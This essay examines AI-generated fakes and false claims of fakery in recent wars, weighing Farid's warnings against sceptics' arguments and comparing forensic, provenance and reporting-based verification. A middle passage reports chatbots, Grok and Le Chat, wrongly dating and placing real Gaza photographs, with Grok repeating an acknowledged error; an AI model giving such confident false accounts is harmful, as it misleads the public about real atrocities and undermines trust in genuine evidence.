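War photographs may be especially prone to this error. The chief executive of ZeroGPT told Blachez and colleagues that blur, high contrast and unusual lighting can make a real picture look synthetic, and that news images from conflict zones often have several of these qualities. He advised users to combine his detector with reverse image searches and other checks, much as Farid does.

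### Denial on both sides

Supporters of both sides dismissed real evidence. According to an analysis by the company Accrete for Bloomberg, five accounts in a Hamas-aligned network regularly claimed that real footage from Israel was AI-generated. Others claimed that a news conference by the director of a bombed Gaza hospital was "A.I. generated", although several sources had filmed it from different positions.

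ISD's *How The Specter of AI Has Distracted from The Reality* (2024) sampled posts from the first weeks of the war. Of those that mentioned a specific authentic image or video, 62% wrongly called it AI-generated. But ISD had selected posts that already referred to AI, so the figure doesn't measure how often people doubted war images in general.

People also denied real deaths without blaming AI. The BBC's *Omer and Omar* describes two four-year-old boys killed within days of each other. Omer Siman-Tov died when Hamas attacked his kibbutz, and commenters called him a paid actor. Omar Bilal al-Banna died in an Israeli airstrike, and Israel's official X account said that a video of his body showed a doll. Such accusations of staging are older than AI, and they suggest that some of those who blamed AI in other cases would have found another excuse without it.

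In May 2025, a video from an aid site in Rafah showed a masked man making hand signs in front of a crowd of Palestinians waiting for food. Users on X called it AI-generated. Farid saw no obvious signs of that. He noted that details stayed the same as the camera panned back and forth, and that the wind and voices fitted the picture (NBC Miami, 2025). NBC News also matched the fences and light poles to satellite images, which was better evidence of where the video came from than anything in the file. Farid said that generative AI "casts a long shadow", a metaphor he had also used with Bloomberg in 2023, and that people can use it to deny inconvenient facts.

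That summer, chatbots also cast doubt on real photographs. X users asked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, about pictures of hungry children in Gaza. DW's *Fact check* (2025) found that Grok placed one girl in Iraq in 2014, although an Associated Press photographer had taken her picture in Gaza City that July. When Senator Bernie Sanders posted photographs of Yazan Abu Ful, a malnourished two-year-old, Grok dated them to Yemen in 2016. Atkinson's *False claims about Gaza photos based on mistake by Elon Musk's chatbot* (2025) reports that people repeated this answer on Facebook and elsewhere.

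Grok also misidentified an AFP photograph of nine-year-old Mariam Dawwas, taken on 2 August 2025, as one taken in Yemen in 2018. It eventually acknowledged the error, then repeated it the next day. Critics accused a French lawmaker who had shared the photograph of spreading disinformation. AFP's account, published by Arab News as *Grok, is that Gaza?* (2025), adds that the French chatbot Le Chat made the same mistake, even though its developer trains it partly on AFP's articles.

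Unlike the error about the burned body, Grok's errors were to call real photographs miscaptioned, not AI-generated. Refuting them therefore meant finding the originals in the news agencies' archives, which give the photographer, place and date.

In May 2025, users of the social network Bluesky decided that Saeed Ismail, a 22-year-old raising money online to feed his family in Gaza, was an AI creation. They pointed to his blanket, which had the words "pealistic" and "spfcation" woven into it. Garbled lettering is a common flaw in AI images, but it also appears on real goods. Ismail posted more photographs and a video of the blanket, but people still called him fake. Novak (2025), in *The Rise of AI Is Making Life Even Harder for Real People*, confirmed that he was real by checking his identity card and having him walk around on a video call and show the view from his window. The fundraising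 site GoFundMe also verified his campaign.

Rev. Howard Arson, the pseudonymous user who led the accusations, plausibly explained such mistakes to Novak by saying that people who see about as many synthetic pictures as real ones in their feeds assume the same proportion everywhere. Arson took the accusation down but remained "very skeptical" that Ismail existed.

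## Whether fakes or doubt do more harm, and whether checking can keep up

In October 2023, less than two weeks after Hamas attacked Israel, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* that fears about AI-generated misinformation were overblown. Their main point is that demand limits misinformation more than supply does. False stories were plentiful and easy to find long before image generators, yet the average internet user saw few of them. A small group of very active users, often strong partisans or people with little trust in institutions, consumed most of them. Those users could already find all the false stories they wanted, and making fakes easier to produce gives nobody else a reason to look for them. Attention is also limited, so only so many things can go viral.

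Simon and his co-authors also doubted that more convincing fakes would change much. Photoshop had let people make realistic fake pictures for decades, yet fact-checkers still struggled mostly with crude edits and real pictures taken out of context. Because people see far more reliable news than misinformation, AI would have to raise the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as it raised the appeal of reliable news to shift the balance towards misinformation.

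The first weeks of the Gaza war fitted this argument. Alex Mahadevan, who runs a media literacy project at the Poynter Institute, wrote on 19 October that the vast majority of the images and videos fact-checkers had debunked were real footage from other places or earlier years (Poynter). A deepfake of Joe Biden announcing a military draft drew more than 675,000 views on TikTok, but it was months old and very badly made. Simon and Altay (2025) concluded in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that the large effects people had predicted from AI didn't occur in the 2024 elections either.

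### Farid's answer

Farid replies that a few fakes are enough, because the doubt they create spreads to everything else. In a lecture at Berkeley in spring 2026, he also showed students a single fake that did damage directly, a 2023 image of an explosion at the Pentagon that erased more than $500 billion from the stock market within minutes. This account comes from a New York Times profile of Farid, excerpted in the UCLA Faculty Association's *Fake?* (2026). But the drop was brief, and traders who must react within seconds are an unusual audience.

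The sceptics' arithmetic supports Farid's argument more than this example does. Suppose people see 990 real war images for every 10 fakes. If better software raises the share of fakes they believe from 20% to 40%, they are fooled by two more images. If talk of AI makes them reject an additional 1% of the real images, they wrongly dismiss about ten more. As long as most images are real, a small loss of trust in them can cause more mistakes than a large improvement in the fakes.

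Simon and his co-authors would answer that people reject real evidence mainly because of partisanship and their existing trust in the person denying it, not because of AI. By 2017, Donald Trump was already questioning the authenticity of the "Access Hollywood" tape, which had embarrassed him during the 2016 campaign. Simon and his co-authors also argue that excessive warnings about AI can reduce trust in accurate news. This applies to Farid, whose estimate that half of widely viewed content is fake gives his listeners a reason to doubt any picture.

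So both sides think that lost trust in real evidence would be harmful. They disagree about whether AI is causing it.

### What the studies measured

Twomey and colleagues collected 4,869 tweets about deepfakes in Ukraine from the first seven months of 2022. Much of the misinformation in them came from people calling real footage a deepfake. This gives Farid less support than it seems to, because the search terms made such a result likely. Every tweet had to contain the word "deepfake" along with "Zelensky", "Ukraine" or "Putin". People who believe a deepfake don't call it one, so the search missed most of them but picked up people who called something real a deepfake. It also left out tweets in Russian and Ukrainian. The tweets therefore can't show whether believing fakes or rejecting real footage was more common, especially among people living through the war.

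The researchers also cite an earlier experiment in which training made people better at identifying deepfakes but 9% worse at identifying real media. If real images greatly outnumber fakes, such training does more harm than good.

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested denial in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, who learned about a real politician's scandal from either a video or a written story. Some participants then saw a response in which the politician falsely dismissed the story as misinformation. In one experiment, 44% of those who had only read about the scandal said they would not support the politician, compared with between 32% and 34% of those who also saw the denial, according to Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes*. Denial worked even on people from the opposing party. It also worked better than apologising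 or staying silent, as Williamson notes in *How politicians' claims of "fake news" undermine political accountability*. In another experiment, a fact-check eliminated the politician's gain.

However, denial mostly failed against video. This is a problem for Farid's argument, because so much evidence from wars is video. But the researchers published their results before Sora 2 came out, and people who trusted video then may trust it less now. They also compared video with text, so we can't tell from the results whether denial works against photographs, such as the one of the burned body.

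The success of denials against written stories doesn't clearly support Farid either. A politician can dismiss a written story as fake news without deepfakes existing at all. The experiments varied what the politician said, so they show that denial can work, but not that AI is the reason. The sceptics have the stronger case on this question so far.

A newer paper, *Countering AI-Generated Misinformation With Pre-Emptive Source Discreditation and Debunking*, reports two experiments with 1,223 participants. A misleading AI-written article influenced participants' reasoning whether they thought a human or a machine had written it. Warning them beforehand about AI as a source lowered their trust in AI-generated information generally, but didn't significantly reduce the article's influence. Correcting the article afterwards did reduce its influence, and a warning plus a correction removed it. The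 experiments used articles rather than war images, but the results suggest that telling people to beware of AI does less good than telling them what is wrong with a particular claim.

Farid's actual claim is that seeing fakes makes people doubt real footage of the same war. None of these experiments tested it.

### Whether the fakes are still few

Mahadevan's observation about old footage describes October 2023 better than it does 2026. The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026, and The New York Times counted more than 110 AI fakes in two weeks of the war. *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War* (anlen and Alimardani, 2026) reports that Shayan Sardarizadeh of the BBC's fact-checking team, BBC Verify, thought the conflict might already have broken the record for AI-generated content going viral during a war.

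The count of 110 is a minimum because it includes only the fakes that reporters found. It also comes without a matching count of miscaptioned footage, so it can't show that AI fakes are now more common than that older method. Old footage still circulates. In May 2026, a video said to show Iranian missiles hitting an American ship actually showed a 2016 exercise in which the US Navy and its allies hit a retired frigate with missiles (Payne, 2026, *OLD Video Of U.S. Ship Hit By Missiles*). A compilation of supposed American strikes on Iran shared that autumn mixed fakes with real clips from Lebanon and Gaza, according to Full Fact's *Compilation video shared of ‘US strikes on Iran’* (2026).

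The argument about limited attention has held up better. Many of the 110 fakes may have drawn views that would otherwise have gone to old clips from Syria, so that about the same number of people were deceived. But replacing old clips with generated videos still does some harm, because a generated video has no original for a fact-checker to find.

The argument about demand is weakest in a war like this one. Simon, Altay and Mercier relied mostly on evidence from wealthy democracies with many competing news outlets, and they conceded that AI might do more harm elsewhere. Iran's government had cut internet traffic to about 1% of its usual level. When a bomb falls during an internet blackout, millions of people want to see what happened and almost nobody can show them, so for a few hours only fakes may be able to meet that demand.

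Doubt can also put people in physical danger. In *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War*, Alimardani and Rigot (2026) report that during the Israeli attacks of June 2025, Iranians had trouble telling whether evacuation warnings were real, and AI-generated emergency alerts circulated alongside official ones. They trace the distrust mainly to decades of lies by Iran's government and to Israel's own record. AI made an existing problem worse, so its effect was smaller than Farid's argument implies but larger than the sceptics' argument implies.

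The clearest sign of change since 2022 is that a leader's own video may no longer be enough to end a rumour. Zelenskyy dealt with the surrender video by recording one of his own. In March 2026, after people claimed to see an extra finger in a video of the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, he posted the café clip that an AI-image detector later wrongly flagged, and held up both hands for the camera. People then asked why his cup was still full after a large sip. A third video, with the American ambassador, didn't end the suspicion, according to Al-Monitor's *What's real anymore?* (2026). Nobody knows how many viewers were suspicious, and some of them no doubt wanted Netanyahu dead.

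### The missile at Minab

On the first day of the war, a strike on an elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Iran later released a video as evidence that the missile was American, and in early March people began emailing it to Farid. One sender asked whether it was "an internet hoax or an international war crime".

In *The World's Leading Deepfake Expert No Longer Trusts His Own Eyes*, a New York Times profile, Saslow reports that Farid was nearly certain a video of a missile streaking past palm trees and telephone wires was fake. The missile looked like something from a video game, and he had spent the previous few days looking at dozens of convincing AI videos of bombings and plane crashes. His reaction is a small instance of the doubt he warns about, because seeing so many fakes had led him to expect another.

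He then slowed the video down and went through it frame by frame. Respekt's *Přední světový odborník na deepfake už nevěří vlastním očím* (2026), a Czech translation of the profile, reports that he found the camera shake typical of an amateur holding a phone and the geometry of the shadows correct. The short delay between the missile's impact and the sound of the explosion also fitted the speed of sound.

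The last test works because light reaches a camera almost instantly, while sound travels only about 343 metres a second. A bang heard one second after its flash comes from about 343 metres away. Md. Touhidul Islam of the fact-checking site Dismislab applied this to a clip that supposedly showed an Iranian hypersonic missile. Sound from a missile 5 kilometres away should have taken 14.6 seconds to arrive, but in the clip the sound and the lights came together.

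Farid concluded only that he had found no convincing evidence of fakery. He was right not to claim more, because anyone with an editing program can delay a soundtrack by a second, and a genuine video of a different missile would pass all three tests.

Reporters could establish more than an examination of shadows could, because they compared the video with other evidence. NPR matched it to a housing development under construction across the street from the school compound, according to OPB's *Video appears to show U.S. cruise missile striking Iranian school compound* (2026). An expert told NPR that the missile didn't resemble any known Iranian cruise missile. The New York Times' *Video captures apparent strike near boys’ school in Iran* examines videos the newspaper had verified and identifies the weapon as a Tomahawk, which only the American military was using in the war. In those videos,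 the missile hits a Revolutionary Guard naval base beside the school. So the footage is strong evidence about who was firing at that compound, but it isn't enough to support the claim that it shows a missile hitting the school itself.

President Trump first said, "I think it was done by Iran", and later that the Tomahawk was "very generic" and sold to other countries (CBS News). He did not call the video fake in either remark. He could dispute what it meant without disputing that it was real, which is how officials denied responsibility before AI existed.

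When Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph from Minab of rows of small graves dug for the children, some opposition supporters abroad did call it AI-generated. Alimardani and Rigot recount that investigators later confirmed it was authentic.

### Farid's doubts about his own eyes

Farid told his Berkeley students that deepfakes from Ukraine had been fairly easy to recognise, with discoloured explosions and misshapen buildings, while those from Gaza were much better. By the start of the Iran war, short AI videos were "essentially indistinguishable" from real ones, in the profile's words. The comparison is between years, since the war in Ukraine has continued and its fakes have improved too. It also rests on an expert's impression of selected examples, not a blind test. But Farid's mistake about the Minab video, which went in the other direction, makes it more believable that judging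 videos by eye no longer works well.

Farid told WBUR in July 2026 that deepfakes were evading some of the tools he had created. In the profile, he is still confident that he can solve almost any case given enough time, but he rarely has enough time. He puts the half-life of an average social media post at under 90 seconds and says that "within 20 minutes, the whole ballgame's basically over".

Taken literally, those figures would mean that a post has reached all but about one ten-thousandth of its audience within 20 minutes of appearing. That may be true of an average post, but not of the ones that matter here. Reporters and officials argued about the Minab video for days, and people were still watching the sobbing Ukrainian conscript nine months after he first appeared. A check that takes a day comes too late for the first million viewers, but not for newspapers, courts or everyone who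 sees the video the following week.

### Three ways of checking, and how each fails

Expert forensics can examine a file when nobody knows who made it or where, but it is slow. It may also work less well on war footage, which nearly always arrives as files, than on live video calls. In Scientific American's *A deepfake can ruin you before breakfast*, Farid predicts that detection will succeed on live calls first, because a forger on a call has to produce the fake in real time, while someone making a file can spend all day perfecting it.

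The worst weakness of forensic checking is that the public can't tell it from an imitation. On 1 March 2026, the photojournalist Erfan Kouchari photographed the aftermath of a strike on Niloofar Square in Tehran. An X user who claimed to be a visual effects artist posted "heatmaps" of the pictures, along with answers from the chatbots Gemini and ChatGPT, as proof that the photographs were probably AI-generated. The heatmaps appear to be fabricated. İlke Demir, who runs a start-up that traces the origins of content, told anlen and Alimardani that they looked AI-generated, and pointed to a legend that read "Low / High / Map".

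Eight days later, an account calling itself the Empirical Research and Forecasting Institute attacked a New York Times photograph of crowds in Tehran. It used error level analysis, a real technique that looks for parts of a picture with a different compression history from the rest. But the account had analysed a screenshot of an Instagram post, including the app's buttons. Taking a screenshot compresses everything again, so the result could not be used to judge the original. The thread drew more than 600,000 views. The newspaper replied that the analysis misrepresented ordinary compression, but by then many Iranians abroad had accepted the accusation.

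Invented detection results are a harder problem than unreliable detectors, because better detectors make fewer mistakes but can't stop someone from making up a result. Farid wants detectors to show how they reached a result. That would help in court, where lawyers can cross-examine an expert, but it would help less on social media, where a coloured map also looks like an explanation.

Provenance data lets people check a picture without judging its appearance, because later tampering breaks the signature on the file's record. Kouchari could have used such a record to show exactly how he edited his photographs, but he had none. He posted the original and edited versions side by side, predicted that this would convince nobody, and later deleted the post.

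The main weakness is that few people use it. Most eyewitnesses film on ordinary phones, and a missing signature proves nothing, although a liar can claim it shows that a picture is fake. anlen and Alimardani suggest starting with photo agencies, which is sensible because there are few of them and newspapers depend on them. But a signature shows who vouches for a picture. Kouchari was working for a state-affiliated outlet, and people who distrusted the outlet would have had no more reason to trust its signature.

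Reporting that checks locations and witnesses answers the questions people have about a war image. It doesn't depend on flaws in AI software, so it will still work when the software improves. In Niloofar Square, a second photographer, Hamid Vakili, recorded the same scene from another position seconds after Kouchari. In the Minab case, New Lines Magazine's *Investigation Debunks Claims IRGC Bombed Iranian School* shows a journalist starting with eyewitness videos on Telegram within an hour of waking to news of the war.

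But this kind of reporting needs people who can film and an internet connection to send the footage. Iran's blackout removed much of both. Tal Hagin, an open-source researcher, said that even professional newsrooms could not keep up with the amount of material. Footage of an explosion near a boys' school on 28 February remained almost unseen for at least six days, until someone posted it online.
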